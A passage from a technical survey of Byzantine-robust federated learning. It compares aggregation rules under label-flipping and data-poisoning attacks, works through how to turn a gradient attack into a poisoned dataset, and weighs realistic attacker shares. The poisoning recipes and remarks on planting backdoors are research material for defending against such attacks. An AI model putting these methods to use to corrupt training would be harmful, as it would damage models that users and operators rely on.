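In the main tests, ten users trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and one of them changed every label b to 9 − b or to the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The mean did best in every test where each user held a single class. When users had i.i.d. data, softmax regression on MNIST was visibly less accurate with the mean than with the robust rules.

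The tests with one class per user are hard to interpret because the attacker holds all the images of its class. Even if the server excluded the attacker perfectly, the model would be trained without correctly labelled images of that class, so it could classify only about 90% of a ten-class test set correctly.

A larger set of tests trained a small neural network on MNIST, varying the share of labels that the attacker flipped and the Dirichlet parameter β, which is smaller when users' data differ more. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

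| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | all | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
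| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The mean was the best rule in 21 of the 36 combinations tested, including all six with no attack. It was best in half of the other 30, mostly when the attacker flipped only some labels or users differed very strongly. When the attacker flipped every label, the mean was best only at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 and 0.03, LFighter beat it by about 11 percentage points. The theory does not predict this reversal because it addresses a robust rule's worst case, and a rule that happens to identify the attacker does much better. LFighter's success is also unreliable. At β = 0.03, it reached 94.0% when the attacker flipped every label but only 83.1% when the attacker flipped 80% of them.

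The rows without an attack show how much robust aggregation itself reduces performance. At β = 0.01, the trimmed mean lost 14.5 points.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to decentralised learning, where users average models with their neighbours. One attacker among ten users may supply a third of the models that a particular user combines, and a robust rule's error depends on that local share. The weighted mean's error depends only on the overall share, because its weights give every user the same total influence. If the attacker is the only link between two groups of honest users, a robust rule that ignores it also cuts the groups off from each other. Under the weighted mean, a label poisoner who follows the protocol still passes information between them. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the weighted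 mean was the best rule, or among the best, when users held different classes. When their data differed less, FABA and another robust rule, IOS, did better on some networks.

### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove a result that seems to leave no room for weak data poisoners. They study personalised learning, in which user i trains its own model θᵢ and the server keeps a global model ψ. Together they minimise

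$$\sum_i\Big(\mathcal L_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\lVert\psi-\theta_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here 𝓛ᵢ is the sum of the losses on user i's data points, not their average, so a user with more data gets a local model that fits that data more closely. In each round, user i updates θᵢ and sends the server the gradient of the penalty, 2λ(ψ − θᵢ). Training ends when these gradients add up to zero, which makes ψ the average of the local models.

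Suppose λ = 1 and each model has a single parameter, the slope of a line. Ten honest users have plenty of data with a slope of 0, and one attacker wants the global slope to be 1. The attacker can achieve this by data poisoning in three steps.

1. **Find the gradient.** At ψ = 1, each honest user sends 2, so the attacker would have to send −20 to hold the model there.
2. **Find a model that produces this gradient.** Since 2(1 − 11) = −20, an honest user with a local slope of 11 would send it.
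3. **Find data that produce this model.** The attacker takes ordinary inputs x and labels each one 11x. With enough points, its local slope comes close to 11 and the global slope close to 1.

The general theorem is that a convergent gradient attack can drive the global model to a given target if and only if the attacker can choose a dataset that brings the model as close to that target as they like. It assumes that the local losses are convex and the learning rate is constant. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough data consistent with some model will get a local model close to it. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this last property if the inputs are bounded and vary in every direction. (For linear regression, the label noise must also have light tails.) Deep networks generally do not have it, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters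 but not the function, so the data don't determine a unique set of parameters. The theory still applies to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, provided the attacker can construct inputs that produce the internal values needed for the attack.

Boudou and colleagues find that poisoning harms generalisation less than Byzantine behaviour does, but they limit the length of the gradients that poisoned data can produce, so their finding does not contradict this.

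In linear regression, one data point is enough. In the ten-user example, the attacker could submit x = 20 and y = 221. At a slope of 11, the gradient of the loss (20θ − 221)²/2 is −20, which balances the pull of the penalty towards the global model. With 100 honest users, the equivalent point is x = 200 and y = 20,201. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that simple outlier checks could catch a point like this, and that the attacker could instead use many points with ordinary inputs. With ten users, the single point x = 1, y = 31 also works.

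The test used MNIST and ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It first used a gradient attack that infers the other users' total gradient from the global model's last step. It then built a dataset from random images close to the boundaries between classes, where labels give the most information about the model. With 2,000 such images against 60,000 honest ones, the attacker made the model mislabel digits as intended. These images had impossible pixel values. Images with valid pixel values also worked, but the attacker needed many more of them.

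The gradient attack failed when the server replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance. No user can then pull on the global model with a force greater than λ, and ψ becomes the geometric median of the local models. In the example with slopes, ten local models are at 0 and one is at 11, so the median stays at 0. But with f attackers among n users, no algorithm, including this one, can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest distance between honest users' preferred models.

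### Choosing between the mean and a robust rule

Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker choose inputs, labels and the number of data points, while Peng and colleagues let it change only the labels on a dataset of fixed size. This difference does not fully explain the conflicting results, since in the three steps above the inputs are ordinary and only the labels are false.

In ordinary federated learning, a user sends its average gradient at the shared model, and adding more mislabelled images does not make that average larger. But in personalised learning, the user first trains its own model, and an attacker with enough false labels can move that model as far from the global one as it wants. A is then infinite, and the guarantee for the mean no longer holds.

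A can also be infinite in ordinary federated learning. In least-squares regression a label may be any number, so one extreme label can change a gradient by any amount. In softmax regression, an attacker can make its gradient about a thousand times longer by making its images a thousand times brighter. The case for the mean therefore depends on a finite set of classes and on genuine inputs, and a server that never sees the data cannot directly check whether the inputs are genuine.

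The server may be able to enforce a limit on A instead. The proof for the mean uses only A, so it also covers a Byzantine user whose messages stay within that distance. In softmax regression, a server that knows the range of valid inputs can calculate the longest gradient an honest user could send and shorten any that are longer. Unlike the fixed clipping thresholds discussed earlier, this threshold would never change an honest update. It would still allow stronger attacks than false labels do, because real images, as vectors, are usually much shorter than the longest valid input.

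If honest users have similar data, a robust rule reduces accuracy little and protects against much more than false labels. The mean is attractive when each class belongs to very few users, the attackers are few, and the server can limit A. With one poisoned user in a thousand, the mean's floor is a millionth of A². Between these cases, the choice depends on how many labels the attackers flip, which the server does not know. In the MNIST tests, using a robust rule when none was needed lowered accuracy by up to 14.5 points, while under label flipping the mean was about 11 points less accurate than the best defence. But an attacker who can send any vector can make a model trained with the mean useless. A server that cannot rule out such an attacker should use a robust rule and accept the lower accuracy.

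## Methods that use extra information or change the goal

The lower bounds for users whose data differ assume that the server has only the users' messages and must return one model for everyone. Each method below relaxes one of these assumptions but needs something that a real system may not have.

### Trusted data at the server

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a root dataset, a small set of examples (100 by default) that the server itself has collected and checked. In each round, the server trains on these examples as a user would and gets its own update, g₀. It then combines the users' updates in four steps.

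1. For each user's update, it computes the cosine of the angle to g₀. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
2. The cosine becomes the user's trust score, with 0 in place of any negative value.
3. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a long vector.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

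Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that step 2 can discard honest users whose data are merely unusual. Their method, BR-DRAG, also relies on a root dataset, but it pulls each update towards g₀ instead of weighting it. If ĝᵢ is the rescaled update of user i, the server replaces it with

$$(1-\lambda_i)\,\hat g_i+\lambda_i\,g_0,\qquad \lambda_i=c\,(1-\text{cosine}),$$

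where c is between 0 and 1, and then takes the plain average. Suppose that g₀ is (1, 0), c is 0.5 and there are four users.

| User | Update sent | Trust score in FLTrust | Vector that BR-DRAG averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Honest, less typical | (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.68, 0.64) |
| Honest, unusual | (0, 2) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Attacker | (−100, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |

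FLTrust returns (0.85, 0.30) and BR-DRAG returns about (0.80, 0.29), whereas the average of the three rescaled honest updates is (0.53, 0.60). Both methods stop the attacker but move too little in the direction that only the less typical users need. BR-DRAG keeps half of the unusual user's update, but it would keep just as much of an attacker's. If the attacker sent (0, −5), BR-DRAG would turn it into (0.5, −0.5), which would cancel the unusual user's second entry.

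FLTrust did well in tests with 100 users, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with half the images of each class going to a tenth of the users, its test error without an attack was 18%, compared with 16% for plain averaging and 25% for the median. An attack that Cao and colleagues optimised against FLTrust raised its error only to 20%, while an attack designed for the median and the trimmed mean raised their errors to 75% and 72%. Trusted data also remove the requirement that fewer than half the users be Byzantine. FLTrust withstood existing attacks by up to 90% of users on MNIST, and the optimised attack by roughly 40% to 60% of users, depending on the dataset.

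The proof explains little of this success. It covers any number of malicious users, but it assumes that the root data and every user's data come from one distribution. Its error bound is of order σ√(d/m₀) for m₀ root examples, and more data from users does not lower it. The server could achieve about the same bound by training on the root data alone, so the proof does not explain why FLTrust had an error of 5% on MNIST when the root data alone gave 21%. As printed, the theorem also gives the same minimum rate of progress however small the learning rate is, which cannot be right, so a condition must be missing.

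Xiao and colleagues prove convergence for users whose data differ and for any Byzantine share, but under demanding conditions. In their formula for g₀, they treat a gradient on the root data as a sample of the global loss gradient, so the root data must represent all users. The error also vanishes only for one value of c, which depends on the attackers' cosines, so the server would need to know who the attackers were to compute it. For other values, the bound contains a term that no learning rate removes. The default root dataset has 3,000 examples, 30 times as many as FLTrust's. With 40 users on CIFAR-10, that is more than twice what an average user holds.

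*ToFi*, by Xia, Tao and Li, judges users by loss instead of direction. The server measures the loss of each uploaded model on a reference dataset and removes every model whose loss is more than about 0.22 standard deviations above the round's average. To guard against rounds in which every sampled user is malicious, a second filter removes models that change direction too sharply from the previous round. The server then averages the remaining models, giving more weight to those with lower losses.

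Because the loss filter is relative, it removes users even when nobody attacks. If the losses are normally distributed, it removes about 41% of users. Xia and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that attackers must perform very badly to do damage, but small-shift attacks are a counterexample. They offer no proof of convergence. In a CIFAR-10 test, their method still worked when five of eight users sent random noise. However, they took their 500 reference images from the test set, which guaranteed that the reference data matched the evaluation data.

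### When the trusted data represent only some users

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with unrepresentative root data by drawing a growing share of the data from a single class. The table gives the test error in per cent.

| Share of root data from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
| MNIST, optimised attack | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 90 |
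| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised attack | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate bias, but in all columns except the last the root data still included other classes. A missing class is a harder case. In softmax regression with ten classes, each class has probability 0.1 at the start of training. The inner product of the gradients for two images a and a′ is then 0.9(a·a′) if they have the same label and −0.1(a·a′) if they do not. Pixel values are never negative, so a·a′ isn't either. If the root data contain no 7s, a user who holds only 7s therefore starts with a trust score of zero, and FLTrust ignores that user's update.

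Suppose the root data contain all ten digits equally, and 7s resemble each other more than they resemble other digits. The same user then has a positive score. An attacker who labels 7s as 3s scores zero if 7s also resemble all other digits equally. The users' messages alone don't show which of the two is honest, so the server can tell only because it already has 7s of its own.

For many tasks, it is hard to know what a root dataset is missing. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees typed on its phone keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. If employees write about different things from other users, this data will favour the users who resemble them. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) object in *LiD-FL* that a representative dataset can be hard to gather, and that privacy-sensitive applications may not allow the server to have one.

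### Users who differ only in their mix of labels

A server can manage with less trusted data if it knows in what way users differ. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, assume label skew, which means that users hold the classes in different proportions but that examples of any one class come from the same distribution for everyone. Let γ_z be the expected gradient on class z and p_{iz} the share of class z in user i's data. The expected gradient of user i is then

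$$\sum_{z} p_{iz}\,\gamma_z .$$

With ten classes, all honest gradients lie near a nine-dimensional region whose corners are γ₁ to γ₁₀, even if the model has a million parameters. In BOBA, the server first finds the nine-dimensional flat space that best fits the n − f updates closest to it, and projects every update onto that space. It then computes the corners from 20 or 30 trusted examples per class and works out what mix of classes would produce each projected update. It discards updates whose mix includes a strongly negative share and averages the rest.

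Suppose there are two classes, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user with 30% of its data in the first class sends about (0.3, 0.7), which lies on the line through these two points. If an attacker sends (5, 5), the server projects it onto the line and gets (0.5, 0.5), a harmless mixture. If the attacker sends (4, −3), which is already on the line, the server discards it because it implies class shares of 400% and −300%. But the attacker can send (1, 0), as an honest user with only the first class would. It can even send (1.5, −0.5), because the server accepts shares down to −0.5 to allow for sampling error.

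Bao and He prove that, apart from sampling error, the error of BOBA's output is proportional to the Byzantine share times the largest distance between a corner and the honest mean. Attackers who imitate honest users can always cause an error of this order. But the constant is large. With ten classes, 100 honest users and 15 attackers, as in their image tests, the bound is about 1.6 times that largest distance, so it guarantees very little.

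The test results are more encouraging. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Recall is the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly. The third column gives the largest drop in recall for any class, compared with the plain mean.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Largest recall loss, no attack | Lowest accuracy over three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.2 | – | 10.0 |
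| Median | 19.7 | 81.4 | 7.7 |
| Geometric median | 69.9 | 4.1 | 42.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 69.7 | 9.4 | 54.8 |
| BOBA | 69.6 | 2.6 | 68.2 |

A model trained on the server's data alone reached only 23.4%, so BOBA's accuracy came mostly from the users. Overall accuracy can miss a large loss of recall on one class. On MNIST without an attack, Multi-Krum was only 1.4 points less accurate than the mean but lost 20 points of recall on one digit. None of the three attacks targeted BOBA specifically, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

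### A shared representation with personal heads

Label skew does not cover users who want different answers to the same question, such as the two tennis fans. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* gives each of these users a separate linear head on top of a shared part that computes features from the inputs. In each round, users fit their heads to their own data and send the server only a running average of their gradients for the shared part. The server uses an ordinary robust rule to combine these averages.

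In the earlier regression example with true slopes of 1 and 3, the two users' gradients were a fixed distance apart at every model. With personal heads, each user can have its own slope. Once the shared part is correct, both users predict correctly on average, and their gradients for the shared part are zero apart from noise. Attackers can then no longer disguise their gradients as a lasting difference between honest users.

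The paper proves that the average squared gradient for the shared part falls to a floor of order

$$\kappa\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{d_{\text{rep}}}{\tau\,|H|}+\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{\tau}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithms. Here d_rep and d_head are the dimensions of the shared part and of one head, τ is the number of fresh examples per batch and σ² is the label noise. More data per user lowers both terms. The head's term is not divided by the number of honest users, because each user fits its head alone.

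The theorem assumes that one set of features suits every honest user, that κ is small enough, and that users fit their heads exactly. It also assumes that each user has two fresh batches of data in every round, although the paper suggests that in practice users could split or resample their data. If these conditions fail, attackers can still corrupt the features an honest user's head relies on, even though they cannot change the head directly.

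### Separate models and how much to share

Users can also have entirely separate models. Ditto, a 2021 method that Bao and He discuss, trains a global model w in the usual way. Each user then trains a personal model θᵢ by minimising

$$L_i(\theta_i)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta_i-w\rVert^2 .$$

Ditto's personal models do not affect the global model w, unlike those in the equivalence theorem for personalised learning. But Bao and He point out that Ditto still needs w to be robust, since a corrupted w would pull every personal model in the wrong direction.

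*Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) studies how far a user should rely on the others. User i minimises (1 − λ)Lᵢ + λL_H, so λ = 0 means training alone and λ = 1 means full collaboration. The paper identifies conditions under which full collaboration is strictly worse than partial collaboration, and works out how much to reduce λ as users differ more or the server has to tolerate more attackers.

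Estimating a mean shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose each user has m points with variance 100, so the average of its own points has an expected squared error of 100/m. The honest users' true means have variance 1, and our user's true mean is 1 away from their average. Ten of the 100 users are Byzantine, and the server's rule has the best possible κ, 0.125. The averages that honest users report have variance 1 + 100/m, so the rule's error may be as large as

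$$\sqrt{0.125\,(1+100/m)} .$$

In the worst case, this error moves the shared estimate further from our user's mean, to a total distance b. If we ignore the small sampling error of the honest average, a user who gives the shared estimate weight λ has an expected squared error of

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\frac{100}{m}+\lambda^2b^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \lambda=\frac{100/m}{100/m+b^2}.$$

| Points per user (m) | Error alone | Error with full collaboration | Best λ without attackers | Best λ with attackers | Error at that λ |
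|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 7.9 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A user with four data points should still rely mostly on the others, because an estimate from its own data is less accurate than a shared estimate that attackers have shifted. With 100 points, training alone and full collaboration would be equally good if there were no attackers. With attackers, full collaboration is more than twice as bad as training alone, and a weight of about 0.3 is best. A user with 10,000 points gains almost nothing from sharing.

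The user can't observe b, so in practice it would have to choose λ by comparing several values on held-out data. A user with four data points has the most to gain from collaboration but the least data for choosing λ.

Clustered training is a compromise between training one model and training many. Bao and He describe a 2019 method by Ghosh and co-authors that divides users into groups with i.i.d. data and trains a model for each group. If a group is formed correctly, the more favourable guarantees proved for users with a shared distribution apply within it. But attackers may be able to choose their group by imitating its members. Ten attackers among 100 users are 10% of the total, but if they all joined a group with 15 honest members, they would make up 40% of it. In a group with eight honest members, they would be the majority.

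### A list of models

LiD-FL needs neither trusted data nor an honest majority. Its server keeps a list of q models, and the method guarantees only that at least one of them is good. The server must be given a lower bound on γ, the honest share of users. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It picks one model from the list and one user, both at random.
2. The user trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which gives the server a new candidate.
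3. All users vote for one of the q + 1 models. Honest users choose the one with the lowest loss on their own data.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

If 30% of users are honest, a list of three models is enough. Suppose there are four candidates and all honest users vote for the same one. To make the server drop it, attackers would have to give each of the other three at least 30% of the votes. That would take 90% of the votes, and they have only 70%. In general, the list size q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down, where γ is the fraction of users who are honest. When the majority is honest, one model is enough.

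The earlier proof that no method works once half the users are Byzantine doesn't rule out returning a list of models, because the list can contain the right answer for both situations in that proof. The server still can't identify the good model, so each user has to choose one by testing the models on its own data.

Liu and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex losses when all users' data are i.i.d. A round makes progress if the server picks both the best model and an honest user, which has probability γ/q. With 30% honest users and a list of three models, this happens in one round in ten on average. The error that remains after long training is proportional to q/γ, so it is about nine times as large in this case as with 90% honest users and a single model. With 30% honest users and three models, each honest user must also estimate a model's loss to within a fixed tolerance with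 probability above 95.5%.

When users' data differ, honest users may vote for different models. Suppose 20 of 30 honest users vote for model A and the other ten vote for model B. The 70 attackers need only 53 votes to put B and the two remaining models ahead of A, and the server then drops A. The list still contains a model that some honest user chose, but it may not contain one for each group.

### One user with rare data

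Suppose 90 of 100 users are honest and only one of the 90 has examples of some rare class. FLTrust can give this user a positive trust score only if the server has already collected examples of the class. BOBA needs such examples too, and its theorem requires that any 80 of the 90 honest users be enough to determine every corner, so at least 11 honest users must hold the class. With fewer holders, ten attackers could match them in number and supply a false corner. A cluster also needs at least 11 honest members to guarantee that they outnumber the ten attackers.

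Personal heads do not solve the problem if the rare class depends on a feature that no one else needs. A server that uses the median would discard the lone user's gradient for that feature, as it discarded the gradients for rare pixels in the softmax example, and the user's own head cannot use a feature that the shared part does not compute. The theorem on shared representations excludes this case because it requires every honest user's data to vary in every feature.

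A separate model protects the user from attackers but gives it almost no help. If the user in the mean-estimation example has 100 points and a true mean that is 10 away from the others' average instead of 1, its best λ is 0.009, which lowers its squared error from 1 to 0.99. The other users also learn nothing about the rare class from a model that stays with its owner.

LiD-FL could guarantee that its list includes the model this one user prefers, but the list would need 100 models, as many as there are users. The server would pick both that model and that user in about one of every 10,000 rounds.

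## Evidence from real user populations

Google uses federated learning to train next-word and emoji prediction for Gboard, its phone keyboard. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Apple also uses it for Siri, and WeBank, a Chinese bank, uses it for small businesses' credit ratings. The data in such systems are private, so outside researchers cannot use them to repeat their experiments. Whether the attacks described so far threaten these systems depends on the share of users an attacker controls and on how much honest users differ, and experimenters usually set both values themselves.

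### How many users an attacker could control

Most attack papers before 2021 assumed that 20% to 50% of users were malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object in *Back to the Drawing Board* that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of users for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into a device and sends arbitrary updates, as a Byzantine user can. They base these limits on surveys and discussions among specialists (two of the paper's four authors were at Google), not on counts in a running system.

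The argument for the limits is about cost, and it is much stronger against 25% of phones being compromised than against 0.01%. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of infected phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much control over phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords. But 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at the paper's price, which a government or a large competitor could afford.

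It also leaves out fake users. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already block Sybil attacks, in which one person registers many false identities. They say a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument on such accounts and call one malicious user in a thousand an "extremely optimistic" assumption. They add that generative AI makes fake accounts easier to create and run.

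Neither paper counts attackers in a federated system. Facebook's removal of 6 billion fake accounts from its social network suggests that registering accounts is cheap, but it does not show how many escape removal or how many would pass a check that each user has a real phone. The cost of fake users depends on such checks. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that an attack can be as simple as registering several false clients, and that some systems limit how many new clients can join per round.

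*XFED* (2026) also challenges the small estimates, arguing that malware or a compromised software update could take over a significant share of genuine users, and that this is more realistic than creating fake ones. Limiting new registrations would not stop such an attack, because the infected phones would already be registered.

### Simulations with few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the limits they set on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Purchase. FEMNIST contains 671,585 images of letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, and Purchase contains shopping records. Data poisoners flipped labels and used far more data than honest users had. The table gives percentage accuracy under plain averaging, as reported in the paper's introduction.

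| Dataset | Users | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of users | Model poisoning, 0.01% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures are less precise than they look. A later passage gives the FEMNIST losses as about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, which reverses their order. With 1,000 users, the last CIFAR-10 figure, 0.01%, would be a tenth of one attacker.

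Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in production, because the server samples few users and so seldom selects an attacker. In their FEMNIST experiments, the server selected 50 users per round, so with 0.01% of users malicious it would select an attacker about once in 200 rounds. That attacker can multiply its update by 10²⁰ and ruin the model. The paper scores each run by the highest accuracy reached in any round, so the score under model poisoning may mostly measure how far training got before the server first selected an attacker.

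This protection weakens as the server samples more users per round. According to the same paper, production systems may select up to 5,000. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker even if only 0.01% of users were malicious. A server that uses the plain mean would then need some other defence against model poisoning.

The evidence for simple defences is better. Norm bounding clips updates to a maximum length C and averages them. If one of 50 selected users is an attacker, it can move the mean by at most 4% of C. When 0.1% of users are malicious, an attacker is selected in about one round in 20. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the paper's limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point. This held in most settings even when 1% of users were malicious. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and adapted their updates to it, so this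 was a harder test than most of the benchmark simulations.

A longer test ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of users sending malicious updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while norm bounding lost less than five points. But norm bounding needs at most a constant factor more computation than the mean, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 users. Norm bounding with a fixed threshold C has no finite κ, but this lack of a worst-case guarantee matters little if attackers are this rare and honest updates are seldom much longer than C.

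Some robust rules also reduced accuracy more than others when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 users, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched the plain mean's accuracy of 86.6%. The median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

Capping the amount of data each user contributes worked well against data poisoning. Without a cap, a user with more mislabelled data takes more local steps in federated averaging and sends an update with a larger norm. The training app can enforce the cap because a data poisoner doesn't alter the app's software.

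### Later tests and attacks on rare inputs

More recent work partly confirms these results. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users, ten of them selected per round, with plain averaging and no robust defence. They varied the users' data, computing power and network connections, and used text, tables and images. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became unstable, stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

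They also object to attacks that require the honest users' current updates, as many standard attacks do. Such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest user's update and might miss the server's deadline.

Chen and colleagues assume that 1% to 10% of users are malicious, at least ten times the limits given by Shejwalkar and colleagues, so the two papers disagree about what is realistic. Random selection also protects less at these shares than Chen and colleagues suggest. They put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server selects one particular user five times in a row. If ten of the 100 users are attackers, 67% of rounds include at least one attacker, and the chance that five consecutive rounds all do is about 13%.

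Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for some attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues study only attacks meant to lower accuracy on all inputs, but they acknowledge in their appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even when the server uses advanced defences. A backdoor changes the model's output only for inputs the attacker has chosen. Tests of overall accuracy would also miss the false completions of rare names discussed earlier. An attacker who controls 100,000 of a billion phones might outnumber the honest users who have ever typed a particular name.

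The disagreement about large models therefore remains open. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their simulations on small networks and averaged accuracy over many inputs, while El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive their warning from a worst-case bound on estimating a mean. Neither paper measures how much one attacker in a thousand can change a large language model trained on real users' data.

### Handwriting and text from real users

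FEMNIST is naturally divided by writer, with about 200 images per writer. To simulate a larger population, Shejwalkar and colleagues split each writer's images into ten parts with different mixes of characters and treated each part as a separate user. Even their FEMNIST results therefore come from a partly artificial split. Each simulated user had only about 20 images, which makes the sampling error in a user's gradient about three times as large as it would be with all of a writer's images.

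*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) measures differences between users on FEMNIST and on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It examines why plain averaging works well on such data when theory predicts that these differences will slow it down.

When a user takes several local steps, the average gradient along the way differs from the gradient at the starting model. Call this difference bᵢ for user i. For n honest users, the error in the server's step depends on the left side of

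$$\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_i b_i\Big\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_i\lVert b_i\rVert^2,$$

whereas earlier proofs had used the right side. If two users have differences of 3 and −3, the left side is 0 and the right side is 9. At a model close to the best one, Wang and colleagues found that the left side was almost zero on both datasets, while the right side grew slowly with the number of local steps. During training on FEMNIST, the right side was about ten times the left after 50 and 100 rounds.

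The cancellation that Wang and colleagues measured helps plain averaging when there are no attackers, but it does not help robust aggregation. A robust rule's guarantee depends on the variance of the honest updates, which can be large even when the updates cancel in the mean. In the earlier example with fifty users at −1 and fifty at +1, the honest updates average to zero, yet one attacker can push the median to +1. The cancellation may therefore help explain why operators are satisfied with the mean, but it is no reason to expect a median to work.

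The measurements also do not determine G and B, so the breakdown formula cannot be applied to them. They do not separate population heterogeneity from sampling differences either. In the paper's theoretical example, all users share the same true model, and their gradients disagree only because each user has a small dataset with noisy labels. More data per user would remove this disagreement.

The two datasets probably differ in how much disagreement would remain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that people usually agree on an image's label but not on how a sentence should end. Handwriting can still produce some conflicts, since one writer's capital O may look like another's zero. Hospitals may differ in both respects. Chen and colleagues argue that patients with different diseases choose different hospitals, and that large hospitals misdiagnose fewer patients, but they do not measure gradients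 from hospital data.

### Phones and institutions

Researchers call training across phones cross-device and training across organisations cross-silo. The table uses the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

| | Phones | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| Users selected per round | A small fraction | All |
| Data per user | About 50 to 1,000 examples on average | Pooled from many customers or patients |
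| Smallest possible share for one attacker | Almost zero | 1% |

Much of the theory fits institutions better than phones. Institutions have enough data to reduce sampling differences, and they take part in every round, so momentum can average away their noise. A phone can hardly use momentum across rounds. If the server selects 5,000 of a billion phones each time, a given phone takes part once in 200,000 rounds on average, and by then its old gradients are of little use for updating the current model.

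But one corrupt institution matters far more than one corrupt phone. No aggregation rule can have κ below 1/8 if one of ten hospitals is Byzantine, compared with a lower limit of about 0.001 for one phone in a thousand. A hospital with unusual patients may also have the only data on some disease, so a robust rule that discards its update can do harm even when nobody attacks.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning by institutions impractical. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's professionally maintained systems for a long time, and an institution that attacked its partners would break a contract and might commit a crime. Their tests with 50 institutions therefore covered only poisoned data from customers or patients. These attacks had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the false data were spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated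 in a few.

Contracts and criminal law deter deliberate attacks, but a hospital with a faulty scanner or a labelling error can still send wrong updates for months without meaning to. The Byzantine model also covers such faults.

### What operators use and what they can see

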